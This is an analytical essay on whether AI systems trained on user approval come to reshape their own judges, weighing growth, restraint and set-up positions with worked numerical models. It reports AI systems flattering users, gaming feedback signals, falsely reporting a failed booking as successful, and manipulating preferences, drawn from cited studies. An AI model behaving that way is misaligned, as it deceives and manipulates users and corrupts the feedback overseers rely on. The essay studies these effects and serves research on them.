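# Will AI systems that learn from human approval reshape their judges more as they become more capable?

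## How systems learn from the people who judge them

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person, out of far more than anyone could look through. A chatbot writes replies to whatever a person types. Current chatbots run on large language models, which first learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing. Companies improve recommender systems and chatbots in much the same way. They record how people respond, turn the responses into a score, and adjust the system so that it scores higher.

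Here, an evaluator is a person whose clicks, ratings or continued use help train a system or decide which version a company keeps. Some evaluators are paid raters, but most are ordinary users. Someone who lets a video run to the end has judged it, even without meaning to. The feedback signal is the recorded judgement, such as a click, the minutes watched or a thumbs-up.

A score that comes from people can rise because the system has improved or because the people have changed. Whether such changes in people already happen, and whether more capable systems will cause more of them, depends first on how the scoring works.

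### Recommenders

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe four stages. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would engage with each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

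The ranking stage determines what counts as success. In a later release of the code, the trade outlet PPC Land counted 15 predicted reactions, including likes, replies, time spent on a post, blocks and reports, which the system combines into one weighted score. An early reader of the 2023 release found a file in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author counted 150 times as much. Nobody outside the company can tell whether similar weights still apply because, as Bekavac and Mayer found, the ranking components are among the least inspectable parts of the release.

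The predictions come from a loop:

1. The system shows a person some items.
2. It logs what the person does with them: clicks, likes, seconds watched.
3. Software joins each reaction to the data the system held about that person and that item, which makes a labelled training example.
4. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the new examples.
5. The adjusted model chooses the next items.

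At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, this loop can run very fast. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that sends updated parameters to the live servers minutes apart, because people's interests drift and a model fitted to older behaviour becomes outdated. The paper treats this drift as a fact about users that the model has to keep up with. Nothing in the loop records whether a user's interests changed independently or because of what the system showed them earlier.

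A click is a crude signal, since people click on things that disappoint them, and short-video companies often prefer watch time. But raw watch time favours long videos. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a system that corrects for this by comparing each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. A clip that the user watched for at least as long as 90% of those earlier videos scores 0.9. The system treats the top quarter of scores in each batch as positive examples and anything the user marked "dislike" as a negative one, and it ignores the rest in training.

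Kuaishou then chose between versions by a closely related measure, time spent in the app. In a live A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or another, the new recommender raised that time by 0.467% on the main app and 0.741% on its lighter edition. Time therefore serves as both the training signal and the test that a new version has to pass. The engineers also compared training only on reactions to the older pipeline's recommendations with training that included reactions to the new model's own. Including the new model's recommendations improved almost every measure, and likes on the main app went from slightly below the baseline to 2.9% above it.

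### Chatbots

A language model straight from its initial training merely continues text. Post-training is the training that comes afterwards, including training on human feedback, and it turns the model into something that answers questions. The established method relies on paid raters:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater, working from the company's guidelines, picks the better one.
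3. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give any answer a number.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the chatbot towards the kind that scored well.
5. Raters compare answers from the new version, and the cycle repeats.

The third step usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B receive the numbers a and b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The reward model then replaces the raters, because it can score far more answers than they could read.

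Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are a cheaper source of feedback. A company collects conversations with its current model, trains the model towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked, releases the result, and collects again. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses such ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI also says they were an additional reward signal in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which became notorious for sycophancy, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

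The fullest public description of a training loop run on real users comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that paid raters may not share the priorities of the people who use a chatbot. The researchers instead trained on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply from Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Using a million logged replies, with hearts heavily over-represented, they trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply would earn one. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

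One round took 256 high-end processors a day or two, so this loop runs far more slowly than ByteDance's. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes a chatbot that updates continually from its own conversations, but its experiments used a fixed dataset.

### Four ways a score can rise

A thumbs-up carries almost no information about why the person gave it. At least four different things can lie behind a rising score.

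The output may simply get better. For example, a user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, the chatbot finds the misplaced bracket, and the formula works.

The output may score well by catering to evaluators, giving them what they already want to hear or see without changing them. For example, a man who thinks his mayor is corrupt asks about the mayor, receives warm agreement, and gives the answer a thumbs up, but his belief stays the same. Catering is most of what a recommender is meant to do, and there is often no clear distinction between showing a football fan more football and improving the feed.

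A system's output may mislead the evaluator about its quality. For example, a chatbot asked to book a flight might report success when the booking has failed, and the user might rate it highly because they don't learn of the failure until later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this behaviour by training a small language model on feedback from simulated users who could not see the failed booking. The user is wrong about one output, but their standard for judging bookings has not changed.

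Or the evaluator may change. For example, a student might show a chatbot her essays every week and receive praise for all of them. After a year, she might come to find a frank list of faults rude, mark down any reply that contains one, and rate praise higher than she did at the start.

Only the student's case is evaluator-shaping, which is a lasting change in an evaluator's views, tastes or standards, caused by the system, that raises the system's later scores. This definition excludes a good mood that fades by evening, because it doesn't last, and a new taste picked up from a friend, because the system didn't cause it. It would also exclude the student's case if a chatbot's careful criticism had made her harder to please, because that would have lowered the system's scores. Let r(x, e) be the score, where x is the output and e is the evaluator's standing views, tastes and standards. Better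 answers, catering and misleading all raise the score by changing x, while shaping changes e, so that the same x scores higher next year than it does today.

Real cases do not always fit these categories neatly. In Meta's experiment, users tended to put hearts on friendly farewells, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. When hearts were weighted most heavily, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, the model asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Hearts rose by 28%, but only from 1 to about 1.28 per 1,000 replies, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. This case is closest to catering, since the users' habit already existed, but it is hard to believe that many of them wanted a chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

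Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system built to predict clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. The audience can change because individual readers acquire new interests, which would be shaping, or because the mix of readers shifts. For example, a news site that runs inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which raises its average engagement per reader although nobody has changed their mind. Detecting evaluator-shaping therefore requires following the same people over time.

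The term does not imply harm, either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that sets the order of a student's maths exercises. The software is meant to change what the student believes and would be useless otherwise.

### Selection without a plan

Blind selection means keeping whatever behaviour scored well, without the system representing why it scored well. The goodbyes are an example. Replies containing "bye" had earned more hearts, the classifier picked up the correlation, and training made such replies more common. No one at Meta asked for the goodbyes, and the model could have learned them without any notion of how a farewell affects a person.

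Williams and colleagues relied on the same kind of process. Their method sampled replies at random and reinforced the ones that the simulated users liked, with no way of looking for a clever strategy. The starting model had safety training and almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Because the simulated users were designed to reward harmful replies, the experiment is evidence of what blind selection can find when such replies are rewarded, but much weaker evidence of how often real users reward them.

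Influence can also be planned. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. For example, a chatbot might work out that a user gives higher ratings when he feels guilty, and then try to make him feel guilty. One test they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. Foresight is the hard part to establish, because any picture of the world a language model has is encoded in its parameters, and researchers have no agreed way to extract it.

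If changing people took a plan, today's simpler recommenders could hardly do it, and the worry would be about future systems. If blind selection is enough, the process could already be under way. But selection can only strengthen behaviour that gets credit. Whether the output that began a change in someone's tastes ever gets credit for it depends partly on the horizon, which is how far ahead training counts results when it scores an action.

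### Capability, and the three positions

Capability is what a system can do, and people who argue about its effects often have different things in mind.

Scale is the size of a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Kuaishou's engineers enlarged their recommender from 0.1 billion to 8 billion parameters on the same data, and its prediction error fell from 3.57 to 3.19 on the usual training measure, with a fitted curve levelling off at 3.13. Post-training can alter a system without any change in scale. Meta's experiment compared three chatbots that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, and their tones were plainly different. Range of action is what a system can do to or for a person. X's feed arranges existing posts, while a chatbot writes something new for each reader, and a chatbot with a booking tool can also act where the user cannot watch. Carroll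 and colleagues note that range of action affects the incentive to change people, because a system with little power over them gains little by changing them, whereas one that can influence them easily often stands to gain.

The two kinds of product are also becoming less distinct. X's 2025 code uses its language model, Grok, for moderation, annotation and ranking, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on plans to merge language models with the company's recommenders.

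There are three competing positions on whether more capable systems will change their judges more. The growth position is that systems already change their judges through selection, without understanding them, so greater capability will strengthen the effect. The restraint position is that the measured changes are small and slow, and that everything else that influences people keeps them that way. The set-up position is that the design of the training, above all the signal it rewards and the horizon over which it gives credit, matters more than the system's capability.

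The disagreement is partly about which kind of capability matters. The growth position relies mostly on scale and range of action, which bring better predictions of people and more ways to affect them. The set-up position focuses on post-training. Defenders of restraint can accept growth in all three, because they think the limit lies in the evaluators and their lives away from the system.

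## The case that the effect grows with capability

The view that the effect grows with capability is older than today's chatbots. Its best-known statement is a passage in *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell's book about controlling AI. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

### Russell's argument

In the passage, Russell discusses the software that chooses what people see on social media. It typically maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item it presents. Russell thinks that changing users' preferences until their clicks become easier to predict works better than the obvious method of finding out what each user likes and showing more of it. He argues that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he finds it hard to imagine a kind of article that a die-hard centrist would reliably click on.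 The software therefore gains by pushing people towards the extremes.

A hypothetical example shows how changing a reader's views could increase clicks. Suppose a reader with mixed views clicks on one political story in twenty, whichever side it favours, while a committed partisan clicks on one in five from her own side and almost none from the other. Once the software has data on which side she is on, it can fill her feed with that side's stories and get four times as many clicks from her as from the mixed reader. If a run of stories turns the mixed reader into a partisan, the software can keep getting the extra clicks long after that run has ended.

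Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than lukewarm ones, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. This describes what the software gains more exactly than predictability does, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and no company wants more of them. Russell co-authored the paper, and its version of the argument is the better one to test.

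*Human Compatible* then lists the consequences, among them the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. Russell calls this "not bad for a few lines of code" and invites the reader to extrapolate: "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." He has already described the present algorithms as not particularly intelligent, and he relies on this contrast to suggest that if weak systems have done this much, strong ones should do far more.

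That is an extrapolation from a single data point, which is disputed. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that any current one did. Russell's confidence has varied. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, wrote only that theoretical analysis and simulations "suggest" that recommenders learn to manipulate users. He based the link between extremity and predictability on common sense, and complained that the companies' secrecy rules out large-scale experiments. Five months later, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a Senate forum without these qualifications that recommenders learn to manipulate humans and polarise societies, although they are "very simple algorithms".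 He added that more intelligent systems could acquire resources, deceive people about their intentions and act in advance to stop people interfering with them.

In the December statement, Russell also distinguishes the risk of manipulation by language models from the risk with social media. He says a language model learns by imitating human writing and may pick up human goals, including the goal of persuading someone. That process doesn't depend on clicks or ratings. Russell therefore did not simply extend the click argument to chatbots, though others have since done so.

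### Later versions

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, come closest to applying the argument to chatbots. They coin the term "social reward hacking" for when a system uses social cues to shape users' preferences and perceptions in ways that raise short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, personal disclosures or good ratings, at the expense of users' long-term well-being. One of their examples is excessive flattery, which they treat as a by-product of training for approval. They think such hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. Unplanned influence is harder to notice than a scammer, whom people can learn to recognise.

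They expect the influence to deepen as chatbots become more personalised and more agentic (able to carry out tasks for a user). A personalised chatbot can draw on earlier conversations and adapt to one person, which makes it harder to replace. An agentic one creates forms of reliance that conversation alone would not. Both changes could come from giving an existing model memory and tools, so the forecast is mainly about the range of things chatbots can do and has little bearing on the effects of scale.

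Their paper also contains a story that complicates any simple link between intelligence and influence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by following a few preprogrammed rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a system need not be particularly smart for people to become attached to it. If that is right, some of what makes a system influential existed long before large models did, and making models larger may add less influence than proponents of the growth position expect.

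Other recent forecasts are bolder. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) forecasts that systems tuned on vast datasets and by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) will be more persuasive and seemingly empathetic than almost any human, and will exploit users' emotional vulnerabilities to an unprecedented degree. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models competing for simulated audiences, raises the possibility that optimised outputs will increasingly shape or reinforce people's preferences. It allows that this could be good if the content helped people flourish. The growth position concerns the size of the effect, so someone could accept it and welcome the result.

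*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts its users' wishes in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them. Unlike Russell's mechanism, this depends on a model that represents a particular user's values, biases and weak spots, and the change need not raise anyone's ratings. A chatbot that slowly turned its users towards a sponsor's brand would be manipulating them, but it would be shaping its evaluators only if the users it won over then rated it higher.

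The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and so make them more manipulative even if no developer intends it. It also lists factors that could strengthen the effect, such as AI browsers that give a system more data about a user and more influence over what the user does. It finds limited evidence on how large these effects will be.

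### The premises

Without the forecasts about particular products, the argument runs as follows:

1. Companies select systems on a feedback signal that comes from evaluators.
2. Changing an evaluator can raise that signal.
3. Selection needs only behaviour that varies and scores that differ. It does not need a model of the evaluator inside the system.
4. Greater capability widens the range of behaviour and sharpens the search through it.
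5. So more capable systems will change their evaluators more.

Nobody disputes that companies select on feedback. Kuaishou, Meta and OpenAI have all described doing it.

In principle, a system can raise its scores by changing the person who gives them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a man named Bob who hates conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one, he scores it at −100 but becomes a believer, and he then scores each further conspiracy theory at +100. The recommender's total is back to zero after the second recommendation and grows by 100 with each one after that. If training adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the best strategy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him and keep him converted, although the original Bob would not have wanted this.

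They also prove a more general result for a case where a person has two possible sets of tastes and an action switches them permanently from one to the other. If the best long-run average score after the switch beats the best available without it by some margin, then every optimal strategy includes the switch, provided that training looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person responds in a fixed way, without randomness. Capability isn't a variable in the proof, and the result concerns the best possible strategy, which a real system may never find.

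Simulations provide a little more evidence. Carroll and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted according to an existing model of preference change, and compared several recommenders on them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove the users' tastes to a single spot. With random recommendations, the researchers' stand-in for having no recommender, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The result depends on the assumed model of how tastes change, and the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how far this happens in practice.

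The claim that selection needs no model of the evaluator has better support, since Meta's goodbyes and the manipulative replies in the experiment by Williams and colleagues both came from blind selection. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses an even simpler case, the contextual bandit, a common type of recommender that summarises a user's tastes as a fixed list of numbers and refines the estimate after every reaction. The design assumes that tastes never change, but the recommender changes the simulated users' tastes as a side effect of what it shows them. Whether these changes raise its later scores is a separate question.

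This also means that Russell's argument doesn't depend on his comparison of the algorithm to "any rational entity" that learns to modify the user's mind. It does require that the change in users be part of the reason the behaviour scored well. Suppose extreme political videos attracted clicks but left viewers' tastes unchanged. Training would probably still favour promoting them because of the immediate clicks. A recommender's promotion of extreme content is therefore weak evidence that training favoured the behaviour because it changes people.

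The argument depends mostly on the premise about capability. The best reason to believe that premise comes from the obstacles that hold weaker systems back. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can have an incentive to influence people and still not act on it, because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training has settled on a strategy that is merely good enough. More capable systems usually have more data, training and capacity, and they are also more likely to find strategies that weaker systems never try.

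*AI Finds A Way* (2026) supports the same idea from the study of exploits, the unintended ways in which AI systems satisfy their objectives. It warns that increasingly capable models may discover more exploits, and more kinds of them, than people can inspect manually, and that models with more expertise than their supervisors may do things the supervisors cannot judge. But a system can fool a rater about one output without changing the rater's standards, so evidence that capable systems find more exploits does not yet show that they find more ways of changing people, which may be harder to find.

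It also doesn't follow that more capable systems will reshape their judges more just because they have a wider range of behaviour. That range includes better answers as well as more effective ways of changing people, and selection for approval favours both.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose that a system produces 16 different outputs and a company keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the sum of quality, which is what the output earns from evaluators as they are now, and shaping, which is what it earns by changing them. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Quality has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 and shaping has a spread of 0.1, so outputs differ much more in quality than in how much they gain by changing evaluators.

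The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.77 spreads above the mean. Part of that lead comes from shaping, and the part is equal to shaping's fraction of the total variance (the variance is the square of the spread). Multiplying the two gives the average amount of shaping in the winning output:

shaping gained = 1.77 × (shaping variance ÷ spread of the total score)

Here the shaping variance is 0.1² = 0.01, and the spread of the total score is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. Selection therefore raises shaping by only about 0.018.

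Suppose a more capable system has a shaping spread of 0.5, with quality unchanged. Shaping then rises by about 0.39, some 22 times as much as before, although the spread grew only fivefold. This happens because the formula uses the variance, which grew twenty-five-fold. This is the most alarming version of the growth position, since a moderate gain in a system's power over people produces a much larger gain in how much it changes them.

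But a more capable system's answers should also vary more in quality, because it can produce excellent answers that the weaker one could not. If the quality spread rises to 3, shaping rises by only about 0.15. The table shows two more cases.

| Quality spread | Shaping spread | Quality gained | Shaping gained | Shaping's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.018 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 20% |
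| 3 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.15 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.006 | 0.1% |

The effect could grow as a share or as an amount. The share of a system's success that comes from changing people rather than giving better answers grows only if capability widens the spread in shaping faster than the spread in answer quality. If both spreads grow fivefold, shaping's share stays at 1%, but its amount also grows fivefold. If capability widens only the spread in answer quality, as in the last row, even the amount of shaping falls. By this arithmetic, a company that made its chatbot much better at mathematics could weaken the selection for changing its users.

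Of the two parts of the premise about capability, widening the range of behaviour has a large effect in this example and sharpening the search has a modest one. The best of 1,000 outputs lies only 3.24 spreads above the mean, less than twice as far as the best of 16. But this assumes that outputs follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that one output in a thousand contains a powerful way of changing people. A batch of 16 then has a 1.6% chance of including such an output, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. If the worrying behaviours are rare and strong, a sharper search matters a great deal, and experience with weaker systems would give little warning.

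### Credit for later scores

The example so far assumes that the score includes shaping in full. But a lasting change in a person affects their later ratings or clicks. If training credits an output only with the immediate reaction, shaping adds nothing to the score used for selection, and the average shaping gained is zero, even if capability raises the shaping spread to 5 or 50. If training credits a tenth of the later effect, then with a quality spread of 1 and a shaping spread of 0.5, shaping rises by about 0.04, compared with 0.39 under full credit.

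Chatbot training often relies on short-term feedback. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that companies typically collect preferences in single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking chatbots are most appealing. The paper suggests that this may explain why current chatbots are already social and sycophantic, and compares the pattern with social media. This kind of selection is good at finding what users like at first, but it cannot directly reward a chatbot for what its user will come to like later.

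Defenders of the growth position can reply by dropping the assumption that quality and shaping are independent. Flattery, for example, may please a user today and also, over months, make frank criticism harder to take. Suppose the correlation between an output's immediate appeal and its power to change people is a modest 0.2. With a shaping spread of 0.5, selecting on immediate reactions alone would then raise shaping by about 0.18, more than in the third row of the table, where the score included shaping in full. Similarly, in a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that aimed only at users' immediate reactions pushed their tastes to the same spot as the long-term recommender did, though less strongly.

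Training that ignores later scores can still change evaluators, but only to the extent that what pleases people now also changes them. The effect would reverse if what pleases people now tended to make them harder to please later. For example, clickbait attracts clicks today but may teach readers to distrust the feed. If it does, selecting for clicks would make those readers harder to please.

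## The case that the effect is small, slow and held in check

Sceptics doubt that changing people raises a system's reward enough for training to find that strategy, though few deny that training could, in principle, favour systems that change people. Freitas-Groff made this objection in 2021, in reply to Russell's passage about social media. He thought it was hard to make a person's behaviour more predictable, and he expected noise and the gain from showing people what they already like to click on to swamp whatever an algorithm of the time gained by doing so.

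### Noise and easier gains

Recommenders predict individuals badly. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He attributes this to people, who "are just not that predictable", rather than to the algorithms.

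Suppose a woman sees 100 posts a day for a month and reacts to 1% of them. That makes about 30 reactions, and chance would typically shift the total by five or six either way. If a month of recommendations had changed her tastes enough to raise her reactions by a tenth, the total would be about 33, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

But companies judge a new version by its average effect across many users, so noise is a weak obstacle to selection on a large platform. In a test with a million users on each version, an average gain of three reactions per person would be unmistakable. Narayanan similarly says that recommenders are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate, and Kuaishou's live test detected a gain in time spent of less than half a percent.

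Slow effects are harder to select for. Engineers make many changes to an app over six months, so if users grow more attached to it, nobody can tell which change caused this without a test that runs just as long. Narayanan says that companies rarely run such tests because they take too much time. Facebook did run a long test on notifications, and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

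Freitas-Groff's second point is stronger. Showing a keen cyclist more cycling videos raises the score the same evening. Turning a man with no interest in cycling into a fan might take dozens of recommendations, most of which he would skip, and any extra views would come months later. This matches the first row of the earlier table, where shaping supplied only 1% of the gain.

He did allow that an algorithm might profit from introducing someone to a new YouTube channel, because the person may then click on its later videos. He regarded this as informing the person, not changing their preferences. That is reasonable for a viewer who always liked woodwork and learns of a good woodwork channel. It is less convincing for one who had no interest in woodwork, watches the channel for a year and comes to love it. The second case is evaluator-shaping, and it began with a single suggestion from the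 recommender.

Training may also promote extreme videos only because they get immediate clicks. A commenter on his post proposed testing this by asking whether training would promote as much extreme political content if watching it did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would.

A simulation can remove the effect of videos on viewers, which nobody can do with real people. One recommender would be trained on simulated viewers who become more partisan as they watch, and another on viewers who click in the same way at first but never change. If both promoted equal amounts of extreme content, Russell's explanation would fail, because the change in viewers could not be the reason for promoting it. The first group would still have become more partisan, though, so sceptics would also need to show that the system changes people only slightly.

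### The evidence of harm

In an essay calling for work on aligning recommender systems with users' values, Vendrov and Nixon stated as fact that such systems harm relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalise people politically. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four sources they linked to. Two were news articles, which he disregarded on principle. Another studied what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why recommenders should be blamed when email could just as easily be the cause. He was unconvinced either way about whether there was a major problem. A note added to the essay in October 2021 conceded that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", though the essay's main argument did not depend on that evidence.

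In the same exchange, Shah resisted the idea that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning plan towards a goal. He thought most were better understood as repeating what had worked in the past. The growth position relies on this same mechanism, blind selection, so a sceptic can accept the mechanism and still doubt the size of the effect.

Researchers have since gathered much more evidence. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on false and extremist content and concluded that most people see little of it, while a small minority with strong reasons to look for it sees a great deal. In the second half of 2020, for instance, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels, and people who watched those channels were more likely to have already expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment.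 When the far-right network Parler went offline in early 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because people went to similar sites. David Rothschild, a co-author, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it was "very, very rare" for people to start with baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

If that is right, recommenders mostly give people what they already want. But a measure of existing preferences can include some that a recommender helped to create. A man who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2020 might have first found it through a recommendation in 2017. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback loops make it hard to separate the audience's demand from the algorithm's effect. They also expect the harms to be greater outside the United States and Western Europe, where researchers have done much less work.

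Their review covers only false and inflammatory content. A user's patience for long videos, or tolerance of criticism from a chatbot, could change a great deal without affecting any of their figures. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate among researchers even about misinformation, which another commentary in *Nature* called a bigger threat to democracy than people had thought.

Narayanan is only a partial sceptic. He blames the pursuit of engagement for many of social media's problems, but part of his explanation is that it changes what people post. In 2018 Facebook began counting a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and in 2019 it realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation or other harmful material. A former social media producer at Fox News said that their team deliberately posted divisive content to draw comments. A feed can become angrier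 this way while its readers' tastes stay the same, so an angrier feed is weak evidence that readers have changed.

### Vigilance and attention

Other sceptics argue from psychology that people are hard to change. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, makes this case in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He argues that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, humans would have evolved to stop listening. People must therefore have some ability to tell good information from bad, which he calls "open vigilance". He thinks people reject true information more often than they accept false information, and that those who hold false beliefs about vaccines, for example, have nearly always heard the correct version somewhere.

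Mercier adds that attention is scarce. A propagandist gains nothing from publishing a thousand more articles if nobody reads them, and people mostly read articles that say what they already want to hear. He thinks large changes of opinion, such as the growth in support for gay marriage, happen only when an issue stays prominent for years while friends, relatives and colleagues argue about it.

Elections seem to support this view. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that the predicted large effects of generative AI on the 2024 elections did not happen, and gave the difficulty of mass persuasion as one reason. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon pointed out that a large British study of AI persuasion paid participants to talk to the chatbot, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention first. A sceptic can also argue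 that if people who try to change minds usually fail, a system that changes minds only by accident should do worse.

These arguments apply better to propaganda than to products that people choose to use every day. A chatbot already has its user's attention. Mercier says that persuasion can work through a real discussion with someone the listener has no reason to distrust, and cites an experiment in which 20-minute doorstep conversations about trans rights had a small but discernible effect. He couldn't see how to do this on a large scale, but a chatbot can hold such conversations with millions of people at once. Mercier said that he did not know much about language models, but that people who did had failed to change his mind.

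People also seem to need prompting to be vigilant. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut political persuasion by about half. This supports Mercier, since people can evidently resist more than they usually do, but it also means that they were not fully on guard before the warning, and half of the effect remained after it. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests but doubts that this makes deception rare.

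It is also unclear whether vigilance covers the slow changes at issue here. People can check a claim about a candidate's record, but a series of compliments contains few claims to check, and a user who gets used to them may never notice a moment to object.

Most of the evidence that people are hard to change concerns attitudes, but AI systems are trained on behaviour, such as clicks and ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, and that the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour. A small shift in surveyed attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to how much people's clicks and ratings have changed, although signing a petition once is not a lasting change.

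### Push and pull-back

Sceptics often treat three claims as one: that the push on people is weak, that its effect builds up slowly, and that other influences pull people back. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how much the outcome depends on which claim is true.

Let x be the distance, in points on a 0–100 scale, between a person's attitude and where it would be without the system. Each week the system pushes the attitude by a points. Friends, work, other media and the person's own experience remove a fraction k of the distance already travelled:

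x next week = x + a − kx

The attitude stops moving when the pull-back, kx, equals the push, a, which happens at a distance of a/k from where it began. With a push of 0.1 points a week and a pull-back rate, k, of 0.1 a week, it settles 1 point from where it began. With no pull-back, the same push moves it 5.2 points in a year and 52 in ten years.

| Push per week (a) | Pull-back per week (k) | After 13 weeks | After a year | Settles at |
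|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 | 5.2 | never settles |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4 |

The first three rows have the same weak push, but the first ends 1 point away, the second ends 10 points away, and the third keeps moving further away. A weak push therefore does not guarantee a small total effect.

A slow effect is even less reassuring. In this model, the time an attitude takes to get halfway to its resting point depends only on k, the strength of the pull-back. It is about 7 weeks when k is 0.1 and about 69 weeks when k is 0.01. If a system's effect builds up over years, the pull-back must be weak, and a weaker pull-back makes the final effect of any given push larger. Sceptics who say both that the effect is slow and that strong outside influences hold it in check therefore contradict themselves, unless by "slow" they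 only mean that the push is small.

The table also shows why short experiments settle little. After three months, the first two rows differ by about a tenth of a point, and the third is only about half a point behind them. An experiment would have to be very precise to tell these cases apart. The Facebook experiment that Budak and colleagues cite, which found no measurable effect on political attitudes, lasted three months.

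Budak and colleagues rely on pull-back when they argue that effects on attitudes are less likely to accumulate in typical users because they tend to decay quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this premise, as the effects of its conversations faded substantially within months. But the paper leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects. The model assumes that the hundredth push fades as fast as the first, which may not be true.

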